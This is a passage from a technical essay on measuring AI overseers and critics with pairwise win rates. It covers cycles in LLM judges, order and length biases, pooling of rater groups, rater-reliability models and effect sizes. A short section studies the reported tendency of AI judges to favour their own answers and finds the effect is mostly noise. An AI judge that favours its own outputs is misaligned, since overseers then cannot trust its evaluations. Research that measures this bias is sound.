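where "other" covers everything besides the accuracy gap, including preferences on concordant items and mistakes on discordant ones. Around a cycle, the three accuracy gaps add up to zero, because (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*) = 0. If each critic beats the next 60% of the time, the three leads over 50% total 30 points, and all 30 must come from the other influences. At least one win rate is therefore 10 or more points higher than accuracy alone would make it.

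A cycle shows only that differences in accuracy can't explain all the win rates. Whatever else influences them may still matter.

This reasoning holds only if all three pairs are compared on the same items. In an earlier example, overseer A flagged 90% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones, while overseer B flagged 60% and 5%. Suppose a third overseer, C, flags 10% of sound programs. An experimenter who compares A with B on faulty programs, and the other two pairs on sound programs, will get a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even if the raters make no mistakes.

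The cycle also has to be more than chance, so all three of its win rates need to be clearly above 50%. Two of the eight possible sets of results among three overseers are cycles, so if the overseers are equally good, a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. A study of 20 overseers contains 1,140 trios, and some of those will probably be close enough in quality to produce a cycle by chance.

A cycle in one rater's choices on a single program can reveal a mistake even when no one knows whether the program is sound. Suppose overseer A passes the program, overseers B and C flag it, and the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rater was wrong to prefer C to A if the program is sound, and wrong to prefer A to B if it is faulty.

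The absence of cycles doesn't show that raters are responding to accuracy. Raters who always choose the longer critique never produce a cycle, because critiques can be ranked by length. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, acknowledge that counting cycles can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. They also describe a judge that puts the candidates in a random order and answers every comparison according to that order. Its answers are consistent within each run, but its ranking changes from run to run.

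When AI models were asked to prioritise people for homelessness services and emergency care, Llama's choices had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

### Cycles in AI judges' choices

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of cycles in AI judging. The researchers used AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for chat models, and two judges that are now very old, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the preferences. They then looked for contradictions in four trios of models, some closely matched and some far apart.

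| Share of instructions with a contradiction | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% count as ties | 4.0–8.5% | 20.9–22.9% |
| No allowance for near-ties | 0.25–2.9% | 0.25–2.0% |

The figures in the top row include cases such as two ties and a win, though they are often quoted as rates of cycles. The bottom row is much closer to the rate of true cycles, and the weaker judge is no worse than the stronger one in that row. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose answers by their position, so averaging the two orders left many preferences near 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that its remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, which would put answers in a consistent order. If so, GPT-3.5-Turbo is an example of a poor judge with few cycles.

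For GPT-4-Turbo, contradictions were most common when all three models were closely matched. The researchers also had it compare every pair of 20 models and found no cycle in the pooled win rates. When they used a single judgment in a random order for each comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The milder form remained even after averaging. GPT-4-Turbo, as a competitor, won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%.

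### Measurements on newer judges

Tests of newer judges have also found few true cycles when they controlled for order. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. The rate of true cycles was 0.0% for every model on both tasks. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie, and contradictions involving ties affected between 4% and 29% of trios.

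*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on summaries of news articles. Cycles made up at most 1.7% of the trios in which the judge picked the same winner in both presentation orders for all three pairs. In one setting, only 117 of 800 trios met this condition, so the test left out many of the close calls where cycles are most likely.

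Rates are higher in some other studies. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce cycles in 25% of trios. The oldest of the three models had the lowest rate, so newer judges aren't necessarily more consistent.

A low overall rate of cycles can also hide high rates on particular items. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios, depending on the judge, but between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one. On the worst document, 30.4% of one judge's trios were cycles. An experimenter could count the cycles on each item to find those that need a more careful rater.

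Not all published percentages measure the share of trios that are cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to a group containing a contradiction, with ties included. Suppose a judge ranks 14 responses perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. All 14 responses count as non-transitive by this measure, although only 12 of the 364 trios (3.3%) are cycles.

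People produce cycles too, but according to the research review in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), these mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and serious violations of transitivity are rare once researchers allow for random error.

Random error doesn't fully explain AI models' inconsistent choices. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly asked seven models to choose between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise around a single ranking could explain. This happened even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. Populations and half-lives are numbers, so a judge that responded only to the true values would have had a single ranking. The researchers suggest that a model's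 answers can mix several rankings, much as an election combines those of different voters.

Researchers disagree about how useful cycles are for spotting a bad judge. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5's rankings of 20 chat models were further from Arena's human rankings when its choices contained more contradictions. Keeping only the most consistent sets of comparisons raised the average rank correlation with Arena from about 0.86 to 0.89. Brocai and Becker found a link in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant across their 12 combinations of judge and task. On readability, Gemma 3 4B contradicted itself in 27% of trios and GPT-5.4 nano in 11%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' rankings about equally well.

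Brocai and Becker explain that contradictions mostly involve close pairs, where a mistake barely affects the overall ranking. This is a good reason not to reject a judge over a few cycles. It is less reassuring for a developer checking whether a new overseer is slightly better than the old one, since those two overseers are a close pair.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

Many studies compare every competitor only with one fixed baseline. These studies can't detect a cycle or mutually inconsistent win rates, because no three competitors have all been compared with each other. With 20 overseers, including the baseline, 19 pairs are compared and the other 171 are not. The Bradley-Terry model then has 19 differences in strength to fit to 19 win rates, so it fits them perfectly.

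The ranking can still depend heavily on the baseline. In the version of the three-critics example with 67% win rates, the results are:

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, 67% | A, 50% | B, 33% |
| B | A, 67% | B, 50% | C, 33% |
| C | B, 67% | C, 50% | A, 33% |

Each critic comes first with one baseline and last with another. Collecting more votes would only make each of these rankings look more certain.

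Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of models on average. Many of the changes probably involved nearly equal models, but they show that the choice of baseline can change a ranking even without a full cycle.

To remedy this, they compared every model with every other and fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results. This brought the ranking closer to the human one from Arena. With a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% and Kendall's tau from 82.1% to 86.3%. The rise in tau means the number of model pairs ordered differently from Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

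Without the length correction, it fell from 35 to 30. Correcting for length therefore helped much more than adding opponents, although the Arena ranking's own style correction may have favoured that result. A cheaper tournament, which matches each new model with a few opponents of similar strength, worked almost as well.

Comparing every critic with every other removes the dependence on one baseline, but the results still depend on which critics are included. In the three-critics example, each critic has an average win rate of 50%. If a developer enters a copy of B, A takes the lead even though none of the original critics has changed. A's average rises to 56% because it beats both versions of B, while C's falls to 44% because it loses to both.

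### Models that allow cycles

Statisticians have developed models that can represent cycles. One simple version gives each overseer two numbers, *x* and *y*, and sets

log odds that A beats B = *x*_A *y*_B − *x*_B *y*_A

If *y* is 1 for every overseer, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Setting (*x*, *y*) to (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.69) for B and (−0.5, −0.69) for C gives log odds of 0.69 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, which correspond to the 67% win rates in the example. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three critics equal strengths and predict 50% for every pair.

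*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) uses a more general model. Each pair has its own log odds, but the model limits the complexity of the whole table, which stops it from simply fitting noise and lets it predict results for pairs that have never met. On professional matches in the video game StarCraft II, where players choose among competing strategies, their best-predicting model estimated that more than 70% of trios broke stochastic transitivity.

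Because of this flexibility, the model no longer provides an overall ranking. Lee and Chen instead offer a competitor's average strength within a chosen set, but that average can change when someone adds a copy of a competitor to the set, as it did for A. With three overseers, the model also fits any win rates exactly, so it can't be tested. In a study with only a few overseers, the full table of win rates shows a cycle as well as the model does.

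## Raters who err, share a bias or disagree

A cycle shows that something besides accuracy influenced the votes, but not what it was. Raters might make random mistakes, share a bias, or want different things from an overseer. These problems affect a win rate in different ways, and collecting more votes fixes few of them.

### Random mistakes

Suppose A's critique really is better on a share *t* of the items, and raters name the better critique with probability *q*, whichever overseer wrote it. Then

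observed win rate = *qt* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)

If A's critique is better on 70% of items and raters are right 75% of the time, A wins 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons. The first term is the share of comparisons A wins with the better critique, and the second is the share it wins with the worse one because raters make mistakes.

Rearranging the formula shows that random mistakes multiply the win rate's distance from 50% by 2*q* − 1, which here is one half. They make a lead look smaller, but they don't change the winner unless raters are wrong more often than right.

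An experimenter who knows *q* can reverse the calculation, but the correction increases the margin of error along with the lead. When *q* is 0.75, both double, so it takes four times as many votes to reach the same precision. The result also depends heavily on *q*. An observed rate of 60% implies a true rate of 75% if *q* is 0.7, but 67% if *q* is 0.8.

Collecting votes on new items narrows the margin of error around 60% but doesn't correct the raters' mistakes. Collecting more votes on the same items can raise the observed rate if those mistakes are independent. A majority of three raters who are each right 75% of the time is right 84% of the time, which raises the observed rate to 64%. A majority of five raises it to 66%.

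Asking one AI judge the same question several times is a poor substitute for independent raters. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on pairs of answers whose datasets label one answer as better. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the label on 80% of varied user questions, and it gave the same verdict 97% of the time when the researchers sent the same pair again. If it had a fresh 20% chance of error on every attempt, it would repeat its verdict only 68% of the time. Most of its disagreements with the labels therefore return on every attempt. (Some of the labels may be wrong, but asking again wouldn't reveal that either.)

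The formula also holds only if raters recognise A's better work as often as B's. Suppose A is better on 60% of items but, as in the earlier example about ties, its strength is finding obscure faults, so raters recognise its better critiques 60% of the time and B's 90% of the time. A then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 40% of comparisons, and the better overseer loses because the raters' mistakes act as a bias against it.

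### A shared preference for length

Suppose A always writes the longer critique, 20% of votes go to the longer critique whatever it contains, and A wins 45% of the remaining votes. A's overall win rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 56%. With 100 votes, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 66%, which includes 50%, so a careful reader would reserve judgment. With 10,000 votes, it runs from 55% to 57%, and the same reader could wrongly conclude that A's critiques are better.

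Zarei and colleagues had four AI judges compare summaries of science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. The researchers then had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for rewriting until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The average difference fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

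A longer summary can also contain more information, so the 74% doesn't show that judges reward length for its own sake. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using a now very old version of GPT-4 as both competitor and judge. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate against the single copy to below 50%, and so did padding answers with unrelated detail. Asking the model for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

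If that is right, controlling for length can remove part of a real advantage. Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which is reasonable for chat. But an overseer needs more words to report three faults than to report one, so a comparison at equal length would partly penalise it for finding more.

The direction of the bias can also change between generations of judges. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers without improving them and checked whether the verdicts changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, while all five of the 2026 language models they tested tended to penalize them, even when the padded answer was the better one. A correction based on older judges could therefore make a newer judge's results worse.

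Other features of presentation still affect new judges. The better answer lost many votes when it was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or when an invented citation was added. The rewrites may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional, and judges can be right to distrust a dubious citation. Still, an overseer's win rate could depend on the tone of its critiques.

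### The order of presentation

Judges may also favour whichever output appears first or last. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, swapping the order of two summaries of controlled length reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. Judges usually favoured the position next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. With the article at the bottom, it chose the first in both orders for 7% and the second in both orders for 26%.

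Lukassen and colleagues found much smaller effects in recent language models. They took the share of verdicts that changed after a swap and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for the 2026 language models, compared with 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024. It reached 24 points for typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models cost far less to run, so experimenters may well choose them for large studies.

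The summaries in the first study were nearly paraphrases of each other, which probably explains part of the contrast. An order effect is most likely to show when a judge sees little difference between the outputs. The effect also varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026), which estimates a separate order effect for each judge, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 68 and 38 times, respectively.

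The order of the options can affect a judge's choice even when the judge is able to find the flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often picked the sound design in one order but the flawed one when the order was reversed. Another model then checked the explanations given with the correct choices in these cases. Among the more capable models, over 86% of the explanations identified the planted flaw.

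Some published figures for how often a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers are too high because of how researchers read the verdict. One method saves computation by taking the verdict from the first word or symbol the judge would write. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, looked at 924 pairs on which a judge would not have begun with a verdict. When they forced a verdict from the first symbol, 89.7% of the verdicts changed with the order, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its full response.

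### What swapping the order cures

If a judge sees every pair in both orders and the experimenter averages the results, each overseer occupies the favoured position equally often, so position can't favour either of them. But the votes that depended on position remain in the average as half a win for each side.

Suppose a judge decides 40% of pairs by position alone and names the better output in the other 60%. Averaged over both orders, it behaves like a rater who names the better output with probability *q* = 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, so a true win rate of 70% appears as 62%. Swapping the order turns position bias into random error, but it doesn't remove a bias toward length or tone, because these are the same in either position.

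Some experimenters instead discard the pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a reference verdict. On the pairs where a judge's choice changed, its first verdict matched the reference only 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Discarding these pairs therefore removes a lot of noise, but the judges matched the reference on only 60% to 69% of the remaining pairs, so a stable verdict was still often wrong.

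Allowing ties can hide the effect of presentation order on verdicts as well as reduce it. When Zarei and colleagues gave judges an "equal" option and changed nothing else, verdicts depended on the order more often in six of eight settings. Combining that option with a written analysis under separate criteria cut disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%, compared with using neither. But the judges then declared a tie in both orders for more than half of the comparisons and consistently chose a winner in only 9% to 29%. The remaining order effects were mainly in judgments of informativeness, where order still mattered in a median of 43% of comparisons, against 4% for fluency. Comparing two critiques for the faults they cover is more like judging informativeness than fluency.

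Ordinary error can also look like a bias. Several studies found that AI judges favour their own answers even when these are worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of these studies with a control in which the judge saw another model's equally bad answer instead of its own. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout's average preference for its own inferior answers was 35%, only 6.5 points higher than for other models' inferior answers. Across the experiments, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the apparent favouritism. The rest was sometimes substantial, so an experimenter should still avoid using a model to compare its own critiques with another model's.

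### Groups that prefer different overseers

Raters can also disagree because they belong to groups with different preferences. Suppose lay raters cast 60% of the votes and prefer overseer A 80% of the time, while experts cast 40% and prefer A only 30% of the time. A's win rate is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

Experts favour B by more than two to one, but A's published win rate is 60%. A would lose if lay raters cast less than 40% of the votes. The winner therefore depends on which raters the experimenter hired, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would only measure the same 60% more precisely.

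In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much this choice matters in practice. The main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons of answers from six chat models. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair. The two experts disagreed about half the time, which leaves no majority, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other.

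Even on these pairs, the experts' verdict differed from the crowd's 23.6% of the time. Most of these differences involved a tie, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs. Unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, so the true rate of opposite choices is likely higher. The human votes from MT-bench, a second dataset, gave similar results. The benchmark's own authors and outside experts differed on 30.5% of 246 pairs and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

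Yet the six models ranked in the same order in both datasets, whether experts or the crowd voted. A ranking uses each model's average win rate, so reversals that help a model on one pair can cancel those that hurt it on another. Switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Most adjacent models in the ranking were far enough apart that these shifts were unlikely to change their order.

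Chance also affected the ranking of the six models in MultiPref. Neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points apart, and Jha calculates that the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

A longer list packs more models into the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
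|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These figures assume that the models are equally spaced and that each model's shift is independent and normally distributed. They include any change in ranking, even a swap between two nearly equal models, which may not matter to anyone choosing between them. The item-level disagreement is more serious for oversight, because a company that uses raters' verdicts to decide which critiques to act on, or to train a critic, can't rely on reversals cancelling out.

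Jha also asked three open AI judges to compare a sample of the same answers. On pairs where the judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, all three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Over all pairs, these gaps shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and two of them were no longer clearly different from zero.

The lean is modest, but it means that a judge's measured agreement with humans depends partly on which humans supplied the labels. Jha first suspected that noise in the labels explained the lean, but the judge whose verdicts changed least with the order also leaned least towards the crowd. Jha therefore withdrew that explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

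### How the Bradley-Terry model combines groups

The Bradley-Terry model has no term for the rater, so fitting it to votes from raters with different preferences combines those preferences into one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the votes cover all pairs equally, the model ranks the options by Borda count, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an option to another in the set, averaged over the other options.

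The theorem extends the earlier result about total wins to raters who want different things. The ranking it describes can contradict the majority, for example when three of five raters rank three critics A-B-C and the other two rank them B-C-A.

| Critic | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

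Most raters put A first, so A beats each rival head to head. But B has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model ranks B first and predicts that it beats A about 58% of the time, but in fact B wins 40% of the time. If the experimenter had left C out, the model would have ranked A first.

That outcome isn't necessarily bad, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two raters in five. But the Borda count ignores how much each choice matters. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an AI assistant advises students about college. Most of them are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the learned score favours leaving it out, even though including it would inconvenience most users very little and help a minority a great deal.

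When raters' needs differ, the critic that wins most of the votes can be the less useful one on average. Suppose a critic warns about security holes, and each warning wastes a minute for 80% of raters but saves the other 20% an hour. On average a warning saves more than 11 minutes per person, but a critic that omits it would win 80% of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use anonymous comparisons to rank options by average benefit, however many comparisons it has.

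They also find that the model does get that order right, except with some unusual distributions, when each rater's departure from the average is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Random mistakes can meet this condition, but groups with opposing tastes generally don't, because their departures depend on the option.

Giving raters different instructions can have the same effect as drawing them from different groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one scoring model on comparisons by raters who looked for harmless answers, and another on those comparisons plus others by raters who looked for helpful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers, the first model gave the dangerous answer the higher score 4% of the time, and the second did so 25% of the time. A version that predicted a range of scores for each answer showed much more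 unexplained variation on the combined data, even without data on which instructions each rater had followed. Such a check could alert an experimenter to hidden groups of raters.

### Noise or real disagreement?

Most of the formulas so far treat disagreement as noise around a single correct answer. If that is right, the experimenter should combine the raters' votes to estimate that answer. But raters may instead want different things, and then an average describes none of their preferences.

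Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, defend the second view. They argue that qualified people often disagree because they define problems differently or apply different values, and that a majority verdict throws this information away. They trained AI judges to predict the share of raters who would prefer each answer, so that an even split looks different from a split of 80 to 20. (The training votes came from a language model playing various characters, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn such shares, not that it has learned people's.)

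In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people compared each pair of answers to requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They often disagreed, and AI judges matched people's ratings less well on the answers that divided the raters. Such requests have no right answer, so it would be odd to call half of the raters mistaken when they split.

The noise view fits the question of whether a fault exists. If a program crashes on an input that it should accept, raters who call it sound are wrong, even if they are the majority. That doesn't mean every rater deserves equal weight or that the majority is probably right, because one expert may see a fault that nine other people miss. If lay raters prefer A for its clear prose while experts prefer B because it finds the faults, a 60% win rate for A is the wrong answer to which overseer is right more often, not a fair compromise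 between two sets of values.

The two exceptions, discussed above, are items without a single correct verdict and disagreements over how many false alarms to accept for each real problem caught.

An experimenter can separate facts from preferences by asking raters first whether each claimed fault is real and then which critique they would rather receive. If raters disagree about whether a fault is real, the experimenter should investigate, for example by running the program. If they disagree about which critique they prefer, reporting each group's win rate is better than pooling them.

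### Estimating each rater's reliability

If there is a single truth, it makes sense to give better raters more weight. Statisticians can estimate reliability without an answer key because good raters tend to agree with each other. If two raters err independently and are right with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, they agree on this share of items:

*q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)

Three raters provide three such equations for three unknowns. If the first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then the raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. These agreement rates would also fit raters who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the experimenter has to assume that raters are usually right. The Dawid-Skene model (1979) builds on the same idea and estimates the correct labels along with the raters' error rates. It needs several raters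 to label the same items.

Other methods add reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues give each rater *k* an ability θ*ₖ* and set

P(rater *k* prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ*ₖ*(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the overseers' scores. A rater with high ability usually votes for the overseer with the higher score, one with zero ability votes at random, and one with negative ability tends to vote against the ranking.

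Reversing the sign of every score and every rater's ability reverses the ranking but leaves all the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues choose between the two rankings by requiring the raters' abilities to add up to one, which assumes that most raters vote responsibly. When they removed this constraint and ran the calculation from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and the other three produced its reverse.

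The method also needs many votes from each person. Liu and colleagues kept only raters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of the dataset's 33,000 votes. On those votes, modelling raters' ability improved predictions only slightly. It was more useful in simulations where the researchers corrupted some raters' votes. It identified those raters with a score of about 90% on a measure that accounts for both corrupted raters it missed and others it wrongly flagged.

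*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for groups of AI judges that uses their stated probabilities instead of simple votes. It divides the difference between two outputs' scores by a number for each judge, which is larger for judges that are less decisive or less consistent. With eight small, older models judging summaries, the correlation with human rankings was 0.505, compared with 0.494 for a Bradley-Terry model that treated every judge as equally reliable. The reliability estimates correlated more strongly with the absence of cycles in a judge's preferences (0.90) than with how well the judge matched people (0.72).

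The main limitation of this method is that a rater can be consistently wrong. Suppose two raters always choose the longer critique, which is better on 60% of items, and a third rater is an expert who is always right. The first two agree with each other on every item and with the expert on 60%. Solving the three equations gives the first two a reliability of 100% and the expert 60%, when the true figures are 60% for the first two and 100% for the expert. The equations assume that raters err independently, but the first two raters make all the same errors. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without known answers, no such method can distinguish a consistently biased majority from a correct minority.

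The model that Liu and colleagues propose would fail in the same way on the lay raters and experts described earlier. If everyone casts the same number of votes, the larger lay group determines the direction of the ranking, so A comes first and the experts receive negative abilities. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding raters with negative abilities. Excluding the experts here would remove the people best able to judge and raise A's win rate from 60% to 80%. Checking the raters on items with known answers, as suggested earlier, guards against this.

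## How large an improvement a win rate represents

Even with perfectly reliable raters, a win rate shows how often one overseer's output is better, but not how much better. Suppose two new critics each compete against the same old one on 10,000 programs:

- The polished critic finds exactly the same faults as the old one but explains them slightly more clearly. Raters prefer it 99% of the time.
- The vigilant critic writes the same critiques as the old one, except on 1% of programs, where it alone catches a disastrous fault. Raters prefer it on those programs and call a tie on the rest, so its win rate is 1% + 99%/2 = 50.5%.

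If clearer wording saves ten seconds per program, the polished critic saves about 28 hours in total. If each disaster would take 50 hours to repair, the vigilant critic saves 5,000 hours.

The average improvement from using A instead of B is

(share of items where A is better × average gain there) − (share where A is worse × average loss there)

A win rate reflects the two shares but leaves out the sizes of the gains and losses.

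The vigilant critic's advantage is also easy to miss if raters can't call a tie. With ties allowed, the critic would have about ten wins and no losses on 1,000 programs. If the critics were equally good, ten decisive votes would all favor the same critic about once in 500 times. Without ties, raters would choose at random on the other 990 programs, and the experimenter would need about 38,000 votes to reduce the 95% margin of error to half a percentage point.

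### The probability of superiority

The probability of superiority, or common language effect size, is the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from another. The teaching handout *CL* gives an example from McGraw and Wong, who proposed the second name in 1992. Young men averaged 69.7 inches in height and young women 64.3, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.6. If heights follow normal curves, a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time.

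A reader can't work out from the 92% that the average difference is 5.4 inches. The probability would be the same if the difference and both standard deviations were ten times smaller. Brunner (2020) makes this point about medicine in *The Success-Odds*, where a doctor can't tell from a probability of 0.667 how much a patient would benefit.

A win rate can be converted into a standardised difference, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose every critique has a quality score, both critics' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, and raters always choose the higher score. Then the win rate is

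*w* = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as either score.

| Win rate | *d* | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% (the vigilant critic) | 0.02 | 3 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 70 |
| 63% | 0.47 | 92 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 241 |
| 99% (the polished critic) | 3.29 | 798 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which correspond to win rates of about 56%, 64% and 71%. By that standard, CriticGPT's 63% against human reviewers is close to a medium effect. But Cohen's labels describe how easy a difference is to see. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) repeats his illustrations, which compare a small effect to the height difference between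 girls of 15 and 16, and a large one to the difference between girls of 13 and 18. The polished critic's advantage is very easy to see, and its *d* in the table is enormous. The vigilant critic's *d* is almost zero, because a normal curve can't represent a rare but huge advantage.

The same improvement can also produce different win rates. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) considers a treatment that raises the average outcome by one point. Treated patients win 76% of comparisons with untreated ones if outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, but only 64% if the standard deviation is 2. A critic whose work varies a lot in quality would therefore have a lower win rate than a steadier critic with the same average lead.

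Overseers usually review the same items, which complicates the conversion from win rate to *d*. A hard program may lower both critics' scores, and that shared variation cancels when a rater compares them. If the two critics' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a 60% win rate implies a *d* of 0.25, compared with 0.36 if the scores are uncorrelated.

Like an Elo score, *d* doesn't measure accuracy, because the "quality" in the formula is whatever determines the raters' choices. Estimating an accuracy gap requires the separate assumptions about concordant and discordant items set out earlier. Random mistakes by raters also shrink *d*. The mistakes that turned a true win rate of 70% into 60% in an earlier example would cut *d* from 0.74 to 0.36.

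### What a 60% win rate does not mean

If A has a 60% win rate against B, it wins three comparisons for every two it loses. Neither the win rate nor that ratio measures how much better A is, though one news report on CriticGPT took a 60% win rate to mean 60% better. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) warns doctors against a similar mistake. In a trial of the heart drug tafamidis, treated patients had 1.7 wins for every loss, but conventional analyses suggested that the drug reduced risk by 20% to 30%.

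A 60% win rate also does not mean that A is right 60% of the time. As the discussion of ties showed, two accurate overseers can receive the same votes as two poor ones.

A 60% win rate for A also doesn't show that 60% of users would gain from A. People can prefer critiques that don't help them, and the win rate doesn't reveal how preferences vary between raters. Every rater might prefer A on 60% of programs, or 60% of raters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Reporting each rater's win rate would distinguish these cases.

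Medical researchers have a harder version of this problem because they normally see each patient's outcome under only one treatment. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary patients, for whom higher scores are better:

| Patient | Score with treatment | Score without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

Two of the three patients do better with the treatment. But if researchers compare each treated score with each untreated score, the treatment wins only three of the nine comparisons. Conversely, *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) shows that a treatment can win most comparisons between different patients even though it helps only a minority. The paper recommends comparing patients with similar characteristics.

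Studies of overseers avoid this problem when both overseers review the same program, because the experimenter sees both results. The problem arises again if a company gives A to half of its programmers and B to the other half, then compares the two groups person by person.

### Gains against different opponents

Win rates against different predecessors don't show which of two new critics is better, because the one with the higher win rate may have had a much weaker predecessor. For example, if raters respond only to accuracy, a critic that wins 60% of the time against a predecessor that is right half the time has an accuracy of 70%, while a critic that wins 54% of the time against a predecessor that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 98%.

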